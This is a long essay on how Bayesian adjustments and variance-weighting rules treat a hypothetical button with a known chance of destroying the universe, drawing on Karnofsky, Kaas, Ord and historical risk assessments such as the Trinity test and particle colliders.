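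Karnofsky wanted to defend a preference for well-grounded estimates over shaky ones, partly because he thought taking estimates literally left too little reason to investigate them. The follow-up at GiveWell shows how more evidence changes the adjusted value. If K independent estimates all give X, each with an error of X, their average has an error of only X/√K, and the adjusted value is KX/(K + X²). When X is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 with one estimate, about 0.9 with ten, and 5 with 100. When there is little evidence, a second independent reason to believe in a charity raises its adjusted value more than a higher estimate does. Karnofsky warned that formal estimates are seldom independent, since they tend to share data and simplifications. He preferred to look at a charity from several angles and check whether its story held up, which he compared to investigative journalism.

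Critics disputed the model, especially its bell-shaped prior, and *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues at length against both of Karnofsky's posts. But even in his model, s measures the error in the estimate, not the variance of the outcome. He thinks the adjustment should be smaller for a well-understood either-or case than for a poorly understood one. If we know the odds and stakes exactly, s is 0 and m/(1 + s²) equals m.

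In the mugging, he sets s equal to the size of the claim only because the claim is so rough. The naive variance-weighting rule, a cruder version of his proposal, bases s² on the size or spread of the stakes, no matter how well they are known.

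## Why does the variance rule give probable destruction almost no weight?

The naive variance-weighting rule divides an expected value by 1 + s². The button has two possible results, so the obvious choice for s² is their variance. A person can score the possible loss and gain separately, as in a list of costs and benefits, or score the button as a whole. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether to press it, but both give the loss of the universe almost no weight.

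### Scoring the button

With probability 0.5 the person loses 1,000,000, and otherwise they lose nothing, so the loss has a mean of −500,000. Both results are 500,000 away from that mean, which makes the variance 500,000², or 2.5 × 10¹¹. The loss therefore scores

−500,000/(1 + 2.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ −0.000002.

The gain is 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so it scores

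0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

The total is 0.399998 and not pressing scores 0, so under the variance rule the person should press. The total includes 80% of the expected value of the good deed but only about four trillionths of the expected harm from destroying the universe.

Scoring the button as a whole looks safer. Its mean is −499,999.5 and its variance is just over 2.5 × 10¹¹, so it scores about −0.000002, and the person should leave it alone. Scoring whole actions always gives the same answer as expected value about whether an action is better than doing nothing, because 1 + s² is positive and dividing the mean by it can't change the sign.

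The problem arises when someone will force the person to press the button unless they pay a fee. A guaranteed payment has no variance, so the rule counts it in full, and the most they would pay is about 0.000002 units. If the good deed takes an hour, that equals about seven thousandths of a second of the work. By expected value, avoiding the button is worth almost 500,000 good deeds.

The two methods disagree because the scores, unlike expected values, aren't additive. A guaranteed gift of 1 unit scores 1 on its own. If the same gift comes with pressing the button, it raises the button's score by only four trillionths, because the huge variance then applies to the gift too. Whoever lists the costs and benefits can therefore change the decision by choosing which items to group together.

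### Bigger losses, better scores

The size of the loss affects the score in a strange way. Here are the scores for a 50% chance of various losses, with no gain attached:

| Possible loss | Expected loss | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | −0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250,000 | −0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | −0.000002 |

Doubling the loss doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so once the variance is much larger than 1, doubling the loss halves its score. At even odds, a loss of 2 units, or two good deeds, gets the worst possible score, and larger losses score better. An even chance of losing 4 units scores the same as an even chance of losing 1, and an even chance of losing the universe scores the same as an even chance of losing 0.000004 units.

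The variance rule violates stochastic dominance, one of the least demanding principles in decision theory. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. A 50% chance of losing 1 unit (one good deed) therefore dominates a 50% chance of losing 1,000,000 units (everything). Both gambles have a 50% chance of losing nothing, but the first never loses more than 1 unit, while the second has a 50% chance of doing so. Yet the rule scores the first at −0.4 and the second at −0.000002, so someone who follows it would give up almost 0.4 units to exchange the first gamble for the second.

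The same thing happens with gains. In the LessWrong discussion of GiveWell's essay, a commenter imagined that Warren Buffett offers to play a hand of poker, charging nothing if he wins and paying a billion dollars if he loses. The commenter thought it would be preposterous to reply that a game for $100 of his money would be better. Another commenter defended the adjustment, arguing that an offer of a billion dollars may be much less believable than an offer of $100. That can be a good reason to expect less from the larger offer, but only if we doubt that Buffett would pay. The defence doesn't apply if he has already put the money on the table, or if the odds of the button are beyond dispute.

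The variance rule divides by 1 + s², which moves every score towards 0 and so raises the score of a terrible loss. This makes it less cautious than a person might expect of a rule that uses variance. A rule that subtracted a penalty for variance would at least count the button's spread against it.

### Almost certain destruction

We might hope that the score would recover as destruction became more likely. In general, the chance of destruction has a mean of −pV and a variance of p(1 − p)V², so the size of the weighted loss is

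pV/(1 + p(1 − p)V²).

When V is large and p isn't extremely close to 0 or 1, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Dropping it and cancelling pV leaves approximately

1/((1 − p)V).

The probability of destruction has cancelled out of the numerator, and V is now in the denominator. If the universe were worth a thousand times more, the weighted loss would be a thousand times smaller. With V back at 1,000,000, the full formula gives these results:

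| Probability of destruction | Expected loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.000002 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 0.00001 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 0.0001 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 1 |
| 99.9999999999% | almost 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Raising the risk from one in a million to one in two makes the expected loss 500,000 times larger but only doubles the weighted loss. Even a 99% chance of destroying the universe counts for less than a thousandth of a good deed. The loss gets half its proper weight only when the variance falls to 1, which happens when the chance of survival is about one in a trillion. If V were a billion, the chance of survival would have to be a million times smaller.

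The gain also shrinks as survival becomes less likely, so a person who scores the gain and the loss separately will eventually refuse to press. They refuse only once the risk of destruction reaches about 99.9%, where both score about 0.001 in size. The correct break-even risk is about one in a million.

At p = 1 the variance is 0, and the whole loss suddenly counts. Under the variance rule, a person facing certain destruction would give up almost 1,000,000 units for a 1% chance of survival, and then no more than 0.0001 units to remove the remaining 99% risk. By expected value, each percentage point is worth 10,000 units. The person should also refuse to press a button that is certain to destroy the universe, but should press it if a faulty switch makes it fail harmlessly one time in 100, provided that the good deed still happens when the switch fails. The puzzle therefore needs a probability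 of destruction below one, though it can be very close to one.

### How someone could end up with this rule

One way to get the naive rule is to use outcome variance in the formula where Karnofsky's version uses estimation error. The rule then treats the spread of the button's possible outcomes as uncertainty about the value of pressing it, as if that value had been measured with an instrument that is typically wrong by 500,000 units. Without a prior, a reading of −499,999.5 from such an instrument would leave about a 16% chance that the true value was above 0 and about a 2% chance that it was above 500,000, even though the button's best possible outcome is worth only 1. Since the prior puts nearly every action within a few units of 0 and the instrument is so imprecise, the calculation treats the button as an ordinary action that happened to get a very low reading.

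A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly objected to using a bell curve for a programme to prevent asteroid strikes. Such a programme will almost certainly either do nothing or save the world, but a wide bell curve makes it nearly as likely to cause billions of deaths as to prevent them. Another commenter replied that it is still uncertain how likely people are to carry out the programme properly, and whether it would then work. Both points can be right. Uncertainty about the programme's chances is estimation error, and it may justify a large adjustment. The gap between doing nothing and saving the world is outcome variance, which would remain even if everyone knew the exact chances.

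The rule can also be reached by mistakenly assuming that the error is as large as the estimate, however well grounded the estimate is. If the button's expected value is −499,999.5 and its error is also 499,999.5, the score is about −0.000002 again. The two methods agree here because, at even odds, the standard deviation of the outcomes is almost the same as the size of the mean. They differ at higher risks. At 99%, the weighted loss is about 0.000001 if the error is as large as the estimate, compared with 0.0001 under the first method. Even certain destruction counts for only 0.000001, because the assumed error stays large when the outcomes no longer vary.

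*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* helps to explain why very large estimates do so badly under this assumption. It points out that an estimate one standard deviation of error away from 0 favours the estimated value over 0 by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.65. That ratio is the same whether the estimate is 10 or 1,000,000, provided that the error grows in proportion. The falling barometer was stronger evidence for rain, with a likelihood ratio of 4. But the bell-shaped prior makes larger values rapidly less probable, so the larger the estimate, the less able this evidence is to overcome the prior.

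In GiveWell's essay, Karnofsky makes the error grow with the stakes only because the mugger's claim is so rough. He doesn't derive the error from the variance of the outcomes or assume that every large estimate must be rough. But his final formula, X/(X² + 1), uses X for both the stakes and the error, so someone who remembers the formula but forgets the reason for it could easily apply it to the button.

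Karnofsky did not propose the variance rule for cases where destruction is probable, and his later writing rules it out. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) compares two ways of making $100. One is to win a fair coin toss. The other is to invest in a business that may go public. The investor knows very little about the business, guesses that the chance is 60%, and lowers the guess to 50% to be careful. Either way, the investor gets $100 or nothing, with expected winnings of $50 and a standard deviation of $50. The naive rule therefore treats the two opportunities the same if it uses outcome variance.

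Karnofsky distinguishes the two bets by how much the $50 estimate might change if the investor had more information and a better model. The estimate for the coin would hardly change, while the one for the business might change a lot. He imagines an investor whose past bets have paid off only a third of the time. This person should be suspicious of any calculation that shows a profit, but they can still accept the coin toss because they have good reason to trust the $50. They might sensibly turn down the business. The button's stakes are much larger than the coin's, but that doesn't make its odds any less well understood.

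Karnofsky also says he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, even if N were astronomically large, but would refuse to pay a stranger who merely claimed to offer this. Suppose N is a billion. The chance of success is then one in 100 million, and the expected number of lives saved is ten. If saving one life is worth 1 unit, the variance of the outcome is about ten billion, so the naive rule reduces the ten expected lives to about a billionth of a life. By that calculation, the dollar would almost certainly be better spent elsewhere.

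## What would a correct Bayesian adjustment say?

Karnofsky's formula combines an estimate with a prior, so its accuracy depends on the error and the prior we put into it. For the button, the naive variance-weighting rule gets both wrong. It treats chance as error in the estimate, and it uses a prior under which nothing could destroy the universe. Correcting both mistakes brings the expected loss back to about 500,000.

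### Chance and error

An estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value to compare it with. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Steven Kaas's 2013 LessWrong reply to Karnofsky, notes that this true value can itself be an average over unpredictable events, as long as it reflects a full understanding of the problem. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes a similar distinction with the example of a business executive considering several investments. Each investment has a "true" expected value, which the executive's analysts may get wrong, but an investment can be very risky even if their estimate of its expected value is exactly right.

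The button's odds and stakes are known, so its estimation error, s, is 0 and the formula leaves the expected value at −499,999.5. The naive rule wrongly sets s to 500,000, the standard deviation of the outcomes.

This fixes the standing example, but only because the odds are exact. Suppose the risk is 50%, give or take a tenth of a percentage point, so that the expected loss is 500,000, give or take 1,000. With s = 1,000, m/(1 + s²) is about −0.5, a loss of half a good deed, even though the expected loss is almost certainly between 497,000 and 503,000. Distinguishing chance from error is therefore not enough, because the bell curves are also a problem.

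### Two outcomes and a bell curve

In the discussion of GiveWell's essay, the LessWrong commenter who imagined playing poker with Warren Buffett argued that the adjustment mostly works by assuming a symmetric bell curve. Under that assumption, a high-variance action is about as likely to do great harm as great good, so the two nearly cancel out. Buffett's guest can't lose anything, so no possible loss offsets the billion dollars. Another commenter thought that most of the adjustment came from assuming that very valuable actions are extraordinarily rare.

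They were each about half right. If an action is claimed to be worth a million units, with an error of a million, the formula reduces the claim to a millionth of a unit. If we cut off the negative half of the prior, so that the action can't do harm, the same calculation gives about 0.8. The rarity of valuable actions therefore reduces the estimate from a million to 0.8, and the prior's symmetry reduces it further to a millionth, so each accounts for about six orders of magnitude.

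For the button, the naive calculation gives a bell curve with a mean of about −0.000002 and a standard deviation of about 1. On this curve, pressing is about as likely to do good as harm, and the chance of losing more than 10 units is about one in 10²³. The real chance of losing 1,000,000 units, however, is one in two. Centering the curve on −500,000 would also describe the button badly, because most of the probability would lie near a result that can't happen.

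### A prior that rules out disaster

A bell curve also falls extremely fast. Kaas points out that its density ten standard deviations from the mean is lower than at the centre by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 10²². The loss of the universe is a million standard deviations out, where the factor has more than 200 billion digits.

Kaas suggests a test for priors this extreme, adapted here to the button. A magic coin always lands heads if the button is lethal and is otherwise fair, so each head doubles the odds that the button is lethal. If the coin were tossed once a second and kept landing heads, most people would back away from the button within a minute. Someone who really held the bell-shaped prior would need about 720 billion heads in a row before taking the danger seriously, which would take 23,000 years.

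Yudkowsky made a related objection to the example in GiveWell's essay in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. The prior makes values near 10 practically impossible, and the estimate does the same for values near 0. Yudkowsky thought that a person should notice their confusion here instead of settling on a compromise. If the prior and the stated error were both right, an estimate as high as 10 would turn up about once in a trillion tries, so it is much more likely that one of them is wrong. The button with a 50% risk, give or take a tenth of a percentage point, has the same problem, because the compromise of −0.5 is about 500 standard errors from the estimate.

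The bell curve also fits charities poorly. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Shulman also drew the mock conclusion that humanity must be doomed, which he called a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting civilisation, then some work to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely cost-effective, but the prior rules out any charity being that cost-effective.

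The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that this doesn't follow if ordinary good deeds also shape the distant future, because asteroid tracking would then stand out less. He added that a narrow prior might still be right about the benefits people could have expected from their actions at the time. Similarly, the fact that some shares rise far more than others doesn't prove that anyone could have known they were underpriced. These are reasonable defences of a narrow prior for charities, but they don't help with the button, since a person who knows that it has a 50% chance of destroying the universe already expects an enormous loss.

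### Lethal or harmless

A better model of the button has two hypotheses, lethal and harmless. Imagine a million buttons that look the same. One in 1,000 is lethal and certain to destroy the universe if pressed, while the rest are harmless and yield the usual gain of 1. A warning light comes on for every lethal button and for one in 1,000 harmless ones, so a lit warning light has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of the lethal hypothesis.

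The light comes on for all 1,000 lethal buttons and for 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The probability that a button with its light on is lethal is therefore 1,000/1,999, or just over 50%, and the expected loss is about 500,250. Ten heads from the magic coin would have had almost the same effect as the light, since doubling the odds ten times multiplies them by 1,024.

The size of the loss plays no part in working out the probability. It comes in afterwards, when we multiply the two. How rare lethal buttons are to begin with makes a large difference:

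| Prior probability that the button is lethal | Probability after the light comes on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 |

Bayes' rule can therefore justify giving a warning very little weight. But pressing a button with its light on makes sense only if fewer than about one in a billion buttons are lethal. At a prior of one in 1,000, the expected loss is already 1,000 before the light comes on, so a person should not press the button even then.

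After the light comes on, the variance of the button's value is still about 250 billion, because the person doesn't know which kind of button it is. This variance is no reason to shrink the expected loss, because it is what remains after we have combined the evidence with the prior. The s in Karnofsky's formula describes how noisy a piece of evidence is before we combine it with the prior.

### When the risk itself is uncertain

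Now suppose the person doesn't know the button's risk, which is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The expected value of pressing is about −100,000 in the first case and −900,000 in the second. The average is −499,999.5, exactly what it would be if the risk were known to be 50%. The same holds for any spread of possible risks, because the expected value, (1 − p)b − pV, is linear in p, so its average depends only on the average of p.

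The total variance is also the same, but its sources differ. It comes entirely from chance with the coin toss, and entirely from ignorance about the button when the button is either lethal or harmless. If the risk is either 10% or 90%, 64% of the variance comes from not knowing the risk and 36% from chance. A rule that uses only the total variance treats these cases alike, which is fine for a single choice because pressing has practically the same expected value in all of them.

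The difference would matter for repeated choices. If each press is a separate coin toss, the universe has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten presses. If a single coin toss determines whether the button is always lethal or always harmless, the universe has one chance in two of surviving all ten.

Karnofsky argues that equal probabilities can deserve different weights. He compares a coin toss with a business that may go public, and says the 50% estimate for the business should count for less because its basis is shakier, even if it already includes an attempt at a Bayesian adjustment. He also thinks people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of their reasoning. Both ideas favour keeping the money in the business case, but they conflict over the button. Hesitating means leaving it alone, while giving less weight to a shaky estimate of −500,000 makes pressing it look better.

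A supporter of expected value would ask whether the shaky 50% is the person's best estimate. If the grounds for it suggest a lower figure, the person should use that figure and calculate again. Even at 5% or 0.5%, they would still have an overwhelming reason not to press. If they have already made every correction they can think of, they should keep the 50%.

### Counting the prior twice

An estimate should be corrected for the base rate only once, but it is easy to repeat the correction when the estimate is someone else's. Suppose an engineer knows that one button in 1,000 is lethal, sees the light come on and correctly reports a 50% risk. Her manager thinks this sounds high because lethal buttons are so rare, and multiplies the odds by 1/999, although the engineer has already taken that rarity into account. This cuts the risk to about 0.1%. If a minister does the same to the manager's figure,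 the risk falls to about one in a million, and pressing looks almost as good as not pressing.

Kaas raises this problem and quotes a comment by Oscar Cunningham, who pointed out that people who give estimates have usually already applied their own priors. We should therefore adjust their figures only where our priors differ from theirs. If the manager has good reason to think that one button in 10,000 is lethal, she should replace the engineer's prior with her own, which gives a risk of 9%. The engineer could make this easier by reporting the likelihood ratio of 1,000, which anyone could combine with their own prior. Kaas repeats this advice from an older blog post but concedes that it is often impractical when there are many hypotheses.

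The person making an estimate may also have included only part of the prior. They may have allowed for the inefficiency of charities but not for the other ways a project could fail, or quietly dropped any reasoning that led to a figure too good to be true. It is then hard to know how much more to adjust the estimate. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended discounting twice. Kaas didn't think this was their most important disagreement, and he accepted that an intuitive adjustment might well be better than taking an estimate literally.

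An estimate that leaves out the prior should be adjusted for it once. Russell illustrates this with muggers who are equally likely to have a one in 10¹⁶ or a one in 10²⁰ chance of being honest, and a victim who can't tell them apart. The victim should halve the higher estimate and multiply the lower one by 5,000, because both should move to the average. Russell also suggests a more realistic model, in which people's errors in estimating odds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so their estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

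To apply the same model to the button, suppose that the odds of destruction for buttons like this centre on 1 to 1,000, with a standard deviation of a factor of 100, and that a tester's errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The tester reports even odds without considering how rare dangerous buttons are. Applying Karnofsky's formula to the logarithms of the odds moves the middle estimate to about 1 to 4. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives a risk of about 30%, so the expected loss is about 300,000. This is quite a large Bayesian adjustment to the risk. It depends on how reliable the tester is and how rare dangerous buttons are, and would be the same whether the universe were worth ten units or ten billion.

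### How extreme must the prior be?

In the reply, Kaas mainly argues that Karnofsky's method defeats the case for reducing existential risks, such as human extinction, only if the prior is extreme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) funded the reply and had an interest in its conclusion, because it works on risks from AI and relies on donations. But Kaas begins with an example in Karnofsky's favour.

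Suppose a donor is considering a centre that invents "metawidgets". There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets don't exist and are worth 0, a 50% chance that they have a modest use, such as repairing printers, and are worth 1, and a 0.01% chance that they do something as impressive as curing lung cancer and are worth 100. The modest use contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the impressive one contributes 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. An analysis then gives a value of 100. Half the time, this kind of analysis finds the true value, and the rest of the time it gives one of the three values at random. It therefore gives 100 with probability 2/3 if that is the true value and 1/6 if it isn't. This likelihood ratio of 4 changes the ratio of the contributions to 50 to 4, which raises the expected value only from 0.51 to about 0.54.

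Karnofsky is right about the metawidgets, but the result depends on the numbers. If the analysis were right 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 298, and the extreme possibility would contribute about six times as much as the modest one. The extreme possibility would also dominate if its value were a million instead of 100, with the same probability. Extreme values stay unimportant only if their probability falls fast enough as they grow.

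The average and the middle value are the same in a bell curve, but not in every prior. Karnofsky said that his argument would also work with a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Kaas, following a commenter called Guy Srinivasan, replied that the average of a log-normal distribution is higher than its middle value, because the best cases pull it up. If the natural logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the middle value is 1 but the average is about 1.65. The gap grows quickly as the distribution widens. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the average is 14 times the middle value, and if it is a factor of 100, the average is about 40,000 times the middle value. Adjusting the logarithm and then converting it back gives the middle value, which is lower than the expected value.

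A log-normal prior therefore gives extreme values far more probability, though Kaas was unsure whether this would decide any real dilemma. A log-normal quantity is never negative, so the prior can't describe the value of pressing the button, though it could at most describe the size of the loss.

Kaas then considers priors with heavier tails, in which extreme values become improbable more slowly. In one example, a charity saves at least 10 lives with a million dollars, and the chance that it saves more than X lives is proportional to 1/X^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Anybody could rule out most of the million charities at a glance, so a prior of one in a million is less prohibitive than it sounds. A donor also doesn't have to be sure of finding the best charity, because a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives has the same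 expected value as saving 1,000 for certain. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 is enough to raise the probability from one in a million to 1%.

If the prior's tail falls more slowly than 1/X, the prior expected value is infinite, and Pascal's mugging returns. Karnofsky thought this was a reason to reject such priors, and that any reasonable prior with a faster-falling tail would support his broad conclusions. Kaas replied that a prior has to come from a model of the world, and that we can't choose one because we like the decisions it leads to. Even if the tail falls faster, evidence may still outweigh the prior.

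Kaas works out how low a probability would have to be in practice by assuming that either an estimate is correct or the project achieves nothing. He compares an estimate that research on risks from AI saves eight present lives per dollar with international aid, which saves a life for about $1,000. Aid is better only if the estimate has less than about a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. Kaas allows that the estimate could be too high by a few orders of magnitude, and one in 10,000 is not an absurdly low probability for a figure this speculative. His argument is much stronger if future generations count, because the probability would then have to be far lower. For the button with its warning light on, the prior would have to be below one in a billion.

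### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied in the comments that nothing he had written made any particular event extremely improbable. His prior was about how good an action is compared with other possible actions. Suppose one action seems to have a one in 10¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, and another has a 50% chance of saving one life. The first looks vastly better, but its chance of success may be lower than it seems. The second may also do more good than it seems to, because the person it saves may help others, with some small chance of an enormous effect on the future. Karnofsky thought people who relied on vast payoffs tended to neglect this.

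Indirect effects are a good reason to doubt that two charities differ by a factor of a billion, but a weak reason to press the button. If they made the good deed worth 1,000 units instead of 1, the break-even risk would rise only to about one in 1,000. They would also occur only if the universe survived.

Karnofsky also argued that a very low prior can be reasonable. If someone says they will pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, we have to give some numbers a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. Hearing them announce the number then raises its probability to more than 50%. Kaas had made a similar point about meeting a friend by chance in a foreign country. The odds against it may be billions to one beforehand, but a good look at the friend's face is enough to overcome them.

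They disagreed more about past experience. Karnofsky had argued that many actions could once have seemed enormously valuable on a rough calculation, but few had turned out that way. Kaas thought that a handful of failures proved little if supporters had claimed only a modest chance of success for each project. If five projects each had a 10% chance, all five would fail 59% of the time, so their failure favours the view that such claims are worthless by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. A long record of failures would be much stronger evidence.

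Karnofsky said he agreed with the title of Kaas's reply and always had. In his view, the adjustment rules out giving to a charity that offers little more than a tiny chance of a vast benefit, but not to one with a strong case that its work will make a difference. Kaas also denied that donors should support whichever charity names the largest number. Neither thought enormous stakes alone made an estimate believable, or justified dismissing one backed by good evidence. They still disagreed about how strong a charity's case had to be, and probably about whether MIRI's was strong enough.

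## How should doubt about a warning change the probability of destruction?

In the standing example, we know the button has a 50% chance of destroying the universe. Outside a thought experiment, somebody has to estimate that probability and may get it wrong. Nobody can measure it by pressing the button repeatedly, so the person deciding has to rely on an argument and judge how good it is.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings to NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair defence of using rough probabilities, but we still need to know how far to adjust them in case the experts are wrong.

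### When the argument may be flawed

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A complete estimate also has to cover the possibility that the argument contains a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

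P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is sound. The second term is the same calculation for a flawed argument. The total is a weighted average, so it lies between the two risks.

Ord and his co-authors suppose that the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe would be one in 1,000 if the report were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, which comes to just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report had been flawed.

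The adjustment is enough to change the decision about the button. If the risk were one in a billion, pressing it would have an expected value of about 0.999 good deeds. After the adjustment, the expected value is about −0.001, so the person should not press it, though only by a small margin.

Doubt lowers the risk when the argument is a warning. Suppose an argument gives the button a 50% chance of destroying the universe, but is only 10% likely to be sound. Even if the button is perfectly safe when the argument is flawed, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. On the same assumption, greater doubts give these results:

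| Chance that the warning is sound | Risk of destruction | Expected value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | −500,000 |
| 10% | 5% | −50,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | −5,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | −499 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million | about 0 |

Pressing the button would make sense only if a person were at least 99.9998% sure that the warning was mistaken. However, a 0.1% doubt about the safety report was enough to make its conclusion useless.

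If a warning turns out to be mistaken, the risk goes back to what we would have assumed without it, not to zero. If one button in 1,000 is lethal anyway, the total risk is 5.09% rather than 5%. If the people who gave the warning had already allowed for their own mistakes, we shouldn't discount their figure again.

To show how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. Sometimes the mistake is in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Sometimes the mistake is in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that it was 20 to 40 million years old,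 before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

A second argument can reduce the doubt considerably. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This doesn't work if they share an assumption, since a single mistake could then undermine both.

Ord and his co-authors also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value after all, the risk in their example is about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

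### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have assessed several experiments that might conceivably have destroyed the world. These assessments all concerned very small probabilities, so they show how doubt affects a safety argument but not what a justified 50% warning would look like.

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly calculated that an atomic bomb might become hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he raised this with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Their calculations convinced them this would not happen, and the first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. A 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, explains that the reaction would not sustain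 itself because a section of air, however hot, would lose more energy through radiation than the nuclear reactions supplied.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), by the physicist Adrian Kent, examines this history. The 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe. It mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than the analysis allowed, and recommends further work. Yet in an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe said he thought the number was far too large and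 suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

The physicists had a strong argument that the first term of the formula was practically zero, but nobody seems to have estimated the second. Compton's limit of three in a million was not especially cautious. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations.

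Nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory carefully calculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb and got it wrong. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant physics but had left an important reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The mistake makes it harder to believe that arguments like the one about the atmosphere never fail, although it doesn't reveal a flaw in that argument itself.

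### Particle colliders

In the late 1990s, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven in New York, might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would gradually convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Another feared outcome was vacuum decay, in which a region of space falls into a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. Vacuum decay is the closest real counterpart of the button because it might destroy the observable universe.

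Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or causing large numbers of stars to explode. One group concluded that the chance of a fast strangelet catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year run was below two in 100 million. Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. He thought that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Another group wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a CERN panel on the question, thought it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population, although doing so gives the expected number of deaths.

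Kent said that 120 was not his estimate. The physicists had calculated an upper limit, and if current theories are correct, the real risk is zero. But if we rely only on the limit, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

The strangelet argument also had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is 150,000 times the limit of two in 100 million, so the total risk could be far above the limit unless a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed.

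The argument did have a gap. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that nobody survives to observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us whether catastrophes were rare or we had been extraordinarily lucky. They instead estimated the rate of catastrophes from when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen to a planet at most about once in a billion years. If natural events would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year.

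Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identified a mistake in this argument as well. An asteroid or a black hole can't destroy a planet before it forms, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence of how common these catastrophes are. The reasoning works only for events that would also have prevented the planet from forming, such as vacuum decay. The revised paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes, uses the Earth's formation date for vacuum decay and relies mainly on the survival of other planets and old stars for the rest. Kent also objected that the factor of 1,000 falls to ten under more cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year.

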